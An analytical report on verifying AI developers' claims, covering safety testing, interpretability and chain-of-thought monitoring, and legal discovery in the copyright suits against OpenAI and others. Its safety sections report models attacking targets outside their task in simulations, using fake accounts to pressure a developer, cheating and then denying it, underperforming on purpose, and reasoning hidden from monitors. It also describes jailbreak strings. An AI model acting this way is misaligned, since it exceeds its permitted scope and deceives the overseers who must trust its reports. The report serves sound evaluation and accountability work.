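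Developers often fix weaknesses that outsiders report, but the fixes also need testing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous orders. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days after it got access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and released the model on November 17. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed that one layer of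 safeguards was barely working.

### Evidence about a model's aims

Some safety claims are about what the model itself will do, even if no user wants harm. One example is Anthropic's claim that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". To test such claims, developers and outsiders put a model in situations where it could cheat, deceive someone or go beyond its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, resists planted temptations and avoids deceiving users. It also covers outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research.

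UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports one such test. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. All the targets were simulated, and the model's cyber filters were off. The model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

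AISI's simulations are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra will sometimes break a task's rules without being told to. They don't show that it does so in 29.2% of real tasks, because AISI chose scenarios where the problem might appear and removed the filters meant to block it. If a developer reported no bad behavior in similar simulations, its case would be weaker than the number of clean runs suggests, because the model may have recognized the test and behaved well for that reason.

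During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it may not if it comes from awareness of being tested.

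A model's own account of its behavior is not reliable evidence that it is safe. When AISI set cybersecurity tasks for five leading models, every one of them broke the rules, and most did not own up when questioned (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Interpretability research tries to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in that activity. AISI told models to underperform on purpose and compared probes with monitors that read only the models' text. In small models, the probes worked well on easy and hard tasks, while the text monitors got worse as tasks got harder. In a larger model doing a more complex task, both became less accurate, probably in part because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. AISI also knew which models were underperforming,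 because it had told them to. A developer looking for an aim that nobody deliberately gave the model has no known cases to check the probe against. If the probe detects nothing, the developer can claim only that it did not detect the pattern it was trained to find.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several developers and AISI, describes this as a chance to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. A written plan to deceive the user is strong evidence against a safety claim, but harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence for one, because the model may have done the important thinking without writing it down or may have written what a monitor would accept.

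In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some reassurance on the second point. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improvements in basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing, while later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but OpenAI concludes from them that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's own tests that models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than expected. A safety case that relies on written reasoning should therefore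 set a minimum level of monitor performance and require the developer to measure that performance again for each new model.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries face stricter rules than AI developers do, but none of them proves that harm will not occur, even though critics of AI developers often say these industries must prove safety before they can sell or operate anything.

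A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must usually test it on people in controlled trials, and regulators weigh its benefits against its risks. The 3/n limit applies to these trials too. None of the roughly 2,500 patients in the trials of troglitazone, a diabetes drug, suffered liver failure, but the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 800. After regulators approved the drug in 1997, they linked it to dozens of deaths from liver failure, and the maker withdrew it in 2000.

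Aircraft makers must show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not demonstrate this, since they would have to total three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one plane. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts with proof that backups work. For software, they require stricter development and checking when a failure would be more dangerous, rather than assigning a failure rate. These analyses can still be wrong where they rely on judgment. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a flight-control system on the 737 MAX malfunctioned. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

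Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. American regulators use a benchmark of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This number excludes sabotage. For that, regulators specify the attackers a plant must be able to stop, including their weapons and skills, and send teams to stage mock attacks.

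This is the most useful precedent for AI safeguards. A regulator could specify an attacker's budget, skill and time and require a developer to withstand a red team with at least those resources. Clymer and colleagues do something similar when they define a novice. The developer would not have to estimate how many attackers exist, but someone would still have to decide how strong the specified attacker should be.

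Language models differ from nuclear plants and drugs in other ways. Engineers know how metal fatigues and pumps wear out, but nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model or a complete account of how they produce an answer. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer may change a model's filters every few weeks. Saboteurs have to attack each nuclear plant separately, whereas a jailbreak can work on every copy of a model at once. Some differences favor AI developers. They can run millions of tests without endangering anyone, and if they host the model themselves, they can repair it for all users within hours. They cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

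### What developers can honestly claim

When asked to prove that a model is safe, developers can fairly reply that no existing method could do so. AISI, which does not sell models, agrees that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. If a regulator accepted only proof, developers could either release nothing or present weak evidence as if it were conclusive. Requiring every estimate to be cautious also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative safety cases risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

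On this view, honesty requires a developer to disclose what it tested, what it found and how uncertain it remains. OpenAI's November paper is a good example because the company calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases but also publishes evidence that one of its main methods is likely to get worse.

Disclosing a risk does not make it acceptable. A developer might accurately report that it cannot rule out a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to allow the release. Laws against false safety statements would not stop the release, since the statement would be true. The developer also has a financial interest in deciding that the uncertainty is tolerable, while most of the people who would be harmed have no say. A regulator should therefore set the acceptable level of risk before seeing the results and use the developer's disclosures to decide whether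 the evidence shows that the model meets it.

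## Access for the other side's experts

Most tests of a developer's claims require something that only the developer has. Measuring memorization requires the probabilities of individual tokens, counting copied answers requires users' conversations, and finding out what a model can do requires a version without safeguards. In a lawsuit, an expert for the other side gets these only if the developer agrees to provide them or a judge orders it to.

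### What each kind of access can prove

| Access | Claims the expert can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether an ordinary user can get a copied or harmful answer today | How earlier versions behaved, and what the filters hide |
| Programming interface | How often a named version gives such answers to thousands of automated prompts | What the model does without any remaining filters |
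| Output probabilities | Whether the model memorized a given text | How often users see that text |
| Weights | What the model contains, and what it can do without safeguards or after further training | How the finished product behaves |
| Training data | Whether the developer copied a work, and whether control texts are really unseen | Whether the model memorized the work |
| User logs | How often users received copied or harmful answers | What deleted conversations contained |
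| Internal documents and staff | What the developer knew, and which test results it left out | Anything the company never measured |

Testing the public product is inexpensive, but the developer can change the product during the lawsuit. MediaPost reports that the news publishers say OpenAI responded to their suit by adding "blocks and filters" aimed specifically at their works. Courts should not discourage such filters, since they prevent copying. But testing the filtered product can't show what ChatGPT did in 2023, so the expert needs the earlier model.

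Programming interfaces often report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, and only for text the model writes itself. A matched comparison needs the probability of every token in a passage the expert supplies. The developer could run the expert's script on its own machines and return one number per token, which would reveal far less than handing over the weights. A judge should consider this option first if the dispute is only about memorization. This option would not be enough to test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the expert may have to train the model further to bring out the ability.

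### Requests, motions and protective orders

In American civil cases, each side can send the other written questions, request documents or inspections, and question witnesses under oath before trial, in a deposition. A company must choose and prepare someone to testify on its behalf. The federal rules cover material that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. If the other side refuses a request, the party that made it can file a motion to compel.

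These motions often depend on how closely the request matches the claims. In one copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset called English Colang, with a security plan that the parties filed under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Artists suing the image-generator company Midjourney requested all its training datasets, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) limited them to data from LAION, a public collection of links to images. Midjourney had argued that the rest was irrelevant to the artists' claims and too burdensome to produce.

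A protective order then determines who may see the material. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from authors' suits against OpenAI, reserves the label "attorneys' eyes only" for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm. In the news cases, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) allows access to such material for outside lawyers, court staff and experts who sign an undertaking. A party can also give access to up to five of its own lawyers who have no part in business or editorial decisions. With a few exceptions, the newspapers' executives can't read this evidence, and their engineers can't check the experts' work on it.

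Leaks happen even under these orders. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all of Apple's confidential license terms in an expert report, and Samsung employees gained access to them. In 2014 the court made the law firm pay about $2 million in costs. If a developer's model weights leaked, a payment like that would not get the copies back.

### The inspection room in San Francisco

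In September 2024 OpenAI agreed to show its training data to lawyers for a group of authors, which Futurism describes as the first time the company had let outsiders see the data. The New York publishers soon got similar terms. The *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) provides for inspection in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another place OpenAI chooses.

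Visitors give five days' notice, show government identification, sign a log and leave their phones and computers outside. They work on a secured laptop connected to a machine that holds the data. They may record statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy training text into their notes. To use an excerpt in an expert report, they save it in a special folder. OpenAI then has seven business days to produce it or object. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorized copying.

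An expert can count a newspaper's articles under these rules, but trial and error is slow. The inspectors must supply any extra software seven days ahead and get OpenAI's approval, so an expert who finds that a search needs another program may lose a week. A nearly identical *Joint Stipulation* (2025), proposed in a group of authors' case against Anthropic, required five days' notice.

The news plaintiffs say they faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some software and shut down searches in progress. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. They then spent three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself. The law firms for The New York Times and the Daily News group have no San Francisco offices, so lawyers and experts repeatedly flew across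 the country. The publishers estimate that OpenAI's conduct caused them hundreds of hours of work, and they want the company to pay for it.

OpenAI says the newspaper asked for the change to the machine's setup that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper should not have stored results there. OpenAI also says that no data was lost and that the newspaper only had to repeat its searches. How much that matters depends on how long the searches had taken. Regular backups would have prevented the dispute.

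### The search tools

The publishers also say much of this work was unnecessary. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it did "not currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. According to the publishers, it had already searched the data for their articles in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say its staff also built tools to remove personal details from ChatGPT conversations and to test for regurgitation, and had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023.

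The publishers rely heavily on testimony that Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness, gave in April 2026, after the deadline for gathering evidence. Judge Wang had ordered this second deposition on the subject after finding that he was poorly prepared for the first and that the company's objections had obstructed the questioning. The public version of the publishers' motion hides much of his testimony, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the tools could do.

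The motion also quotes some of OpenAI's explanations. In February 2025 the company said the tool the publishers identified did not work in a way that fitted their request. A year later, it told the court that Project Giraffe was trying to answer "a different question", though a closely related one. In May 2026 it said the 78 million conversations had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers reply that this "makes no sense", because OpenAI had spent months opposing production of the conversations on privacy grounds. According to MLex, OpenAI's response to the motion called its disclosures "one of the largest, most complex, and unprecedented productions in American litigation history".

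Some of OpenAI's statements may have been literally true, because a tool that can search 78 million selected conversations may not be able to search tens of billions of compressed ones. But even a limited tool was relevant to the court's decision about which side should do the searching. If lawyers ask a developer whether it can search for their client's work, the developer may interpret "can" narrowly. The lawyers should first ask for a list of every search or test the company has already run for that kind of material, with the dates, data and tools used. A witness can answer that from records, without estimating what a new system would cost.

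### Ben Zhao and the "adversarial posture"

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies over image generators. They chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, as an expert. His team built Glaze, which subtly alters digital art so that models cannot accurately mimic the artist's style, and Nightshade, which alters images so that models trained on them make mistakes. A model trained on enough of these images might draw a purse when asked for a cow.

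The developers objected to showing Dr. Zhao their source code and training data. In *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California weighed the risk of harm against the artists' need for him in particular. The artists argued that an academic does not compete with the companies for customers. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros found that he was nevertheless "in functional competition" with them, because his tools make models like theirs less reliable.

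She accepted Zhao's statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and that the training data would not help him develop them. But he had not agreed to stop building similar tools during the case. She was concerned that what he learned might influence his later work however hard he tried to set it aside, though she did not suggest that he would deliberately misuse it. She therefore required the artists to show that he had "unique knowledge", and found that other experts could do the job. She cited the example of Emily Wenger, his former student, whom another judge had approved in a similar case over Google's objections.

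Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the decision in August 2025. In his *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), he agreed that Zhao's work puts him in an "adversarial posture" toward the developers and accepted that this expanded the idea of a competitor. Zhao may still testify, but without the highly confidential material.

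The developers' concern was reasonable, because nobody can unlearn a weakness they have seen in a competitor's code. Their brief, *Stability AI opposition to Dr. Ben Zhao* (2025), adds that Zhao and the artists refused a temporary pause in this work. It also cites about 19,700 scholarly results for "text-to-image" since 2022 and argues that such a large field must contain another suitable expert.

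A count of papers is weak evidence of how many qualified people would testify, since many authors work for developers or depend on them for models and money. Wenger is better evidence, although Cisneros took no position on whether she would approve Wenger in this case. Requiring an expert to be unique is also harsh, because very few are irreplaceable and a replacement may still be worse at the test the case requires. The ruling would do more damage in a dispute over safeguards, because the most skilled critics are often people who break safeguards for a living, and a developer could call any of them adversarial.

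Judges have options between full access and none. In patent cases, they sometimes temporarily bar people who have seen a rival's secrets from drafting patents in the same field. A judge could similarly bar an expert from releasing tools aimed at the defendants' models for a year after seeing their code. Alternatively, Zhao could design the tests, and a second expert could run them on the confidential material and tell him only the results that reveal no secrets. The artists could still use most of his skill, but they would have to pay two experts.

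### Access to the plaintiffs' tests

Developers also need access to the other side's tests, which is why OpenAI asked for the prompts behind Exhibit J, The New York Times' 100 examples of copied articles. Those examples would represent a 50% success rate if the newspaper made 200 attempts, but only 0.2% if it made 50,000.

An earlier ruling limits such requests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors included ChatGPT's summaries of their books in their complaint. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the court made them disclose the prompts and outputs behind those summaries but not the tests that failed to support their case. Their lawyers had written the prompts, so the failed tests revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. American law protects such material as "work product".

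This protection lets a party search widely and show the court only its successes. Developers can benefit from it too. OpenAI withheld at least one analysis, saying that its outside lawyers had requested it, and Wang declined for now to make OpenAI produce or list all of its regurgitation analyses done after the suits began.

The federal rules only partly prevent selective reporting of test results. An expert who testifies must disclose the facts and data they considered, but a consultant who only advises the lawyers usually need not. A party could have a consultant run 10,000 prompts and give its witness the 100 most favorable results. To prevent this, a judge could refuse to hear any estimate of how often a model behaves a certain way unless the party disclosed every attempt made on its behalf.

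OpenAI has also used these procedures to challenge a key study cited by the plaintiffs' lawyers, telling the court that the lawyers had not disclosed that they funded it. The company says the court granted its motion in October 2026 and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. But Wang refused OpenAI and Microsoft's request for evidence of the newspaper's own use of AI tools because they had not shown how it was relevant to fair use, according to SDNY Blog.

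### Secret DNA software

Criminal courts have dealt with disputes over access to secret software for more than a decade. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping programs when a DNA sample is damaged or contains several people's DNA. These programs estimate how many times more likely the sample would be if the suspect's DNA were in it than if it were not. People can't do this calculation by hand, and programs that make different assumptions can give different answers.

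In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on a program called TrueAllele to link a murder defendant to a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for its source code. The maker offered to let them inspect it if they accepted liability of $1 million for a leak. The prosecution's side also argued that a full review was impractical, because reading 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeals court ordered access under a protective order. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, and how to protect the company's property.

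Other courts have sided with the makers. A California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in 2015 because the defendant had not shown that he needed it. The maker argued that experts could check the program by running it on samples from known contributors. Such tests measure error rates well, but they may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program, and a defense expert then found an undisclosed function that sometimes discarded data from the calculation. The laboratory defended the program but later switched to another one.

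The principle in *Pickett* applies to language models, but the remedy has to be different. An expert can learn much of how a DNA program reaches its results by reading its code. The code that runs a language model shows little about what the model memorized or can do, because that depends on the weights, which nobody can read. The expert instead needs to run the exact version of the model at issue many times on chosen inputs. Because a copyright suit does not threaten anyone's liberty, developers can reasonably argue for less access than in a criminal case, but courts should still not accept a company's measurements unchecked.

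### Neutral experts and joint tests

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Judges seldom do this, but in 1996 a federal judge facing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists. They reported two years later that they had found no good evidence linking the implants to the diseases at issue. A neutral expert in an AI case could examine material that a developer would not show to someone like Zhao. But candidates often have ties to developers, and a jury may trust the court's expert too much. The parties' own experts should therefore be able to rerun the neutral expert's tests.

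A special master is someone the judge appoints to handle part of a case. A master with technical training could have settled many of the arguments over the inspection room, such as whether OpenAI had to install a program, within days. But the law limits what a judge can delegate. In 1998 an appeals court canceled law professor Lawrence Lessig's appointment as special master in a case against Microsoft because the judge had handed him central questions without the company's consent.

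Judges can also question opposing experts together, a practice that Australian courts developed and lawyers call "hot-tubbing". It works well when experts agree on the numbers but not on their meaning. For example, OpenAI's expert and the publishers' experts could each explain why they would divide 24 copies by all conversations or only by those in which users asked for an article. But this format favors confident speakers, and it can't supply data that none of the experts have.

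Joint testing protocols address more of the problem. The two sides agree on the model version, prompts, controls and scoring before anyone sees a result, and the test can run on the developer's machines. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered something similar to check whether deletions had biased OpenAI's chat logs. It took the formula for the sample size from *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers. The formula gave five million rows of conversation data for each of the two samples.

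That is plenty for searches that produce many matches, but not for verbatim copying. If each row is one conversation, at 1.2 copies per million each sample would contain about six copies, and chance alone could easily make that three or ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, each sample would need about 20 million conversations. The parties would have to base the sample size on the rarest event they want to measure. They should also let the other side's expert watch the sampling, since OpenAI drew both samples itself.

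## Independent replication

Replication means having people independent of the original team repeat a measurement, but the term is used for three different exercises. An expert with access to a developer's model or records can rerun the developer's own test on the same model, test the same claim by a second method, or repeat the study on another model.

| Check | If the results agree | If they disagree |
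|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same test on the same model | The reported figure is probably not a mistake or a lucky run | Someone made an error, the setups differed, or chance explains the gap |
| Second method on the same model | The conclusion probably doesn't depend on one test's flaws | At least one test is flawed, or the two measure different things |
| Same study on another model | The finding is probably general | The original may still be right about its own model |

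The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says in its report on third-party assessments that outside assessors seldom rerun every test and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

A successful rerun does not show that the test measured the right thing. Anyone who reran the deliberately flawed memorization test on OLMo would again find that the model repeated about 70% of the passages. Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) reports that the defendants in the Mosaic case object to a witness who, they say, asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and then parroted its answers. If a second person got the same answers from ChatGPT, the answers would be no more reliable.

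Testing a claim with a second method can reveal a flaw in the original test. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Every number in their test was prime. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tried numbers that were not prime and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost none prime. The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version was good at identifying primes.

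When a rerun gives a different figure, the expert has to know how much variation to expect. Suppose a developer reports 62% on 200 questions, and an outsider who asks the same questions gets 58%. If the model is always right or always wrong on 160 of them and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, two runs with the same setup will differ by up to 4.4 points in 95% of cases, so the outsider's result does not refute the developer's. But if each side runs the test ten times and averages the scores, that range shrinks to 1.4 points, and a four-point gap would suggest that the two setups differed.

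### What a rerun needs

To rerun a test, an outsider needs:

- the exact version of the model, with the same system prompt, filters and tools
- every question and prompt
- the settings, including the randomness of sampling, the length limit and the number of attempts
- the scoring code and, if a language model did the scoring, its version and instructions
- the raw outputs

The raw outputs matter most after a developer retires a model, because a second expert can still rescore them when the test can't be rerun. California's five-year record-keeping rule covers the safety documents that developers redact, but not the models those documents describe. Silent updates can also prevent a rerun while a product is still on sale. The Princeton researchers could compare two versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI still offered both under dated names.

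Turning off random sampling does not always make a model's answers identical. In 2025 engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. The number of requests a server handles at once affects how it rounds its arithmetic, and a tiny difference in rounding can change a word. After the engineers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers matched. A developer could use similar software for court-ordered tests, although it runs more slowly.

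Other obstacles are legal or financial. Many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an outsider who reruns a jailbreak test may lose their account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which developers would promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Cost is harder to remove. At one cent per prompt, repeating the 250 million prompts in the New York news cases would cost $2.5 million. An expert could rerun a random 1% for $25,000 and still detect most serious errors.

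### How many public claims outsiders can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the material released with them. The study scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, such as Anthropic's "safe for general use"; incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, such as a jailbreak result reported without the number of attempts; and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

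Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%, and it widens further because claims in the same document tend to share its faults. Another author's rubric might classify some claims differently. The figure also doesn't measure honesty, since whether a claim can be checked is separate from whether it is true. A court that orders a developer to produce its records could verify many claims that the public cannot.

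A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, used a different standard and got a somewhat higher figure. It rated 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. It found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits' overall figures are not directly comparable, partly because outside researchers at Stanford wrote some of the documents Mahule rated. But in both audits, most claims fell short, and the claims that matter most to regulators were the hardest to verify.

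### From open-weight models to closed ones

Outsiders who can't rerun a developer's tests often study an open-weight model instead and argue that the closed one behaves similarly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Experiments on Llama are good evidence that a language model can memorize a whole novel, but poor evidence that GPT-4o memorized a particular one. A judge could exclude an expert's opinion about GPT-4o based on those experiments for the same reason the Supreme Court rejected the inference from infant mice to Robert Joiner's cancer.

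Results from open-weight models sometimes carry over to closed models, but not uniformly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked on 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. An expert could not have predicted either number from the open-weight results alone.

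The argument is stronger if the expert knows what causes the effect and can show that the closed model shares the cause. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models memorize more when they are larger and when a text appears more often in the training data. An expert in a copyright case could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Show that several open-weight models, of different sizes and from different developers, memorized the text.
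2. Use the developer's records to show that the closed model is at least as large and trained on at least as many copies.
3. Predict something observable, such as that the closed model will complete the passages the open-weight models memorized best more often than other passages from the same book.
4. Test that prediction on the closed model, with controls, and report the result even if the prediction fails.

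*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* took a step in this direction by checking its findings about GPT-4o against an open-weight Llama model.

Even a successful argument of this kind shows only that the closed model probably memorized the text. A judge cannot treat the share of a book that Llama memorized as GPT-4o's share. The developer can usually settle the matter by running the test on its own model. If it refuses a reasonable request to run the test, a judge should give little weight to its objection that the models might differ.

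### The "dilution" paper

In October 2026, the authors suing OpenAI lost the use of a study before the court had considered whether its findings were sound. The study concerned market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-written books reduce what human authors earn even if none of those books copies theirs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought this theory could defeat a fair use defense but found no evidence for it in the record.

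OpenAI argued in its September brief that copyright law does not recognize dilution as a harm. The US government called the theory "deeply flawed" in a statement to the court that month, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, sampled 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full texts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and matched the books to daily sales data. They classed a book as having "substantial" AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its segments. Books above that threshold made up 20% of the sample and earned 11.3% of launch-period revenue, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about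 20% by mid-2026.

The headline finding is a fall in revenue per selling book. By early 2026, 19.2 times as many books were selling each quarter as in early 2023, but their total revenue was only 8.9 times as high, so the average fell by about 54%. Much of this fall could have happened without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and accumulates older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. Suppose publishers release the same number of books every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. By the 13th quarter, average revenue per book will have fallen from $1,000 to $169, even though the market hasn't changed.

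Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a better comparison, using each book's revenue from preorders and its first 90 days on sale. By this measure, books with no detected AI text earned less on average in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Cheap AI books with poor sales cannot have lowered this average, because it excludes them. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per human-written book rose 35%.

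This pattern fits dilution, but revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, both for books with AI text and for books without it. The genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers call their comparisons "associational".

Reimers and Waldfogel, two economists who studied the book market with a different method, concluded that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs". Both studies could be right, because Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in different years, not the same authors over time. Established authors could have earned as much as before while newcomers who wrote without AI earned less.

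The study would also have left a gap in the case against OpenAI. It did not show whose models wrote the AI text, or whether a model trained without the plaintiffs' books could have written it. Many of the plaintiffs, such as George R. R. Martin, sell through traditional publishers and not in the self-published market the study covered.

OpenAI and Microsoft contended that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the paper. They asked the court to bar the class plaintiffs from relying on it and to strike a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. The plaintiffs and the paper's authors denied the funding allegation in sworn declarations. On October 2 the plaintiffs gave notice that they would no longer rely on the paper, and four days later Judge Stein granted the motion "without opposition". PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) notes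 that his one-paragraph order does not address who funded the paper or rule on any other evidence of market harm.

OpenAI therefore can't cite the order as a finding that the lawyers paid for the study or that its results are wrong. The same law firm filed a similar notice about the paper in the Mosaic case, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The judge in that case has moved the hearing on expert evidence and summary judgment from October 30 to December 18.

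### Research made for a lawsuit

Judges have reason to be cautious about research that a litigant paid for. The litigant can commission several studies and publish only the helpful one, or choose a researcher whose views it already knows. In a 2008 case over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of research about jury awards because Exxon had partly funded it.

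But excluding all such research would remove most of the evidence about closed models. Only experts in the litigation have searched OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI's count of 24 copies comes from an expert it hired. That expert's role is disclosed, and the other side can question the expert. An academic paper is credible partly because it seems independent, so readers who do not know about its authors' ties to a lawsuit can be misled.

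Preregistration protects against selective analysis. Before seeing the results, the researchers file a dated plan that fixes the question, data, comparisons and cutoffs. If an analyst tries 20 independent comparisons where no effect exists, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Readers who see only that finding cannot tell that the analyst tried other comparisons.

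Three of the dilution paper's authors had preregistered an earlier experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), in which readers compared passages by trained writers and AI models without knowing who wrote them. The dilution paper does not mention preregistration. Its authors report that they fixed the genre groups before the analysis, and they show that books with substantial AI text earned less than their share at every cutoff from 10% to 50%. Showing the whole range helps address the suspicion that they picked a cutoff to get the result, but readers have only their word for when they chose the genre groups. Researchers using existing sales data can still preregister if they file the plan before opening the data. They can also explore half of the data and use the rest to test what they find.

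Disclosure should cover who paid for the research, who proposed the question, who could stop publication, and whether any author is an expert or consultant in a related case. The paper has statements on data, code, ethics and the use of AI in editing, but none on funding or competing interests. PayAuthors describes Chakrabarty as an expert for the class plaintiffs. Readers would have known from a dated statement whether he already had that role when he did the research, and this might have prevented much of the dispute over money.

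Sharing data lets critics test the analysis. Chakrabarty and colleagues published their code and offer the book texts on reasonable request. The sales data came from one of the five largest publishers under an agreement that prohibits release, so outsiders can read the code but can't rerun the central analysis. A large publisher also has an interest in how courts treat AI training. The publisher could let an independent economist run the code on the publisher's computers, or a court could require it to give OpenAI's expert access under a protective order.

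### Tests that nobody can safely publish

Developers can reasonably object to releasing everything others would need to rerun a test. Once test questions are online, later models may learn the answers in training. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school math problems to match a popular public benchmark, and some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on the public ones. Publishing tests about weapons could also teach people how to make weapons, and a full record of successful jailbreaks would help future attackers.

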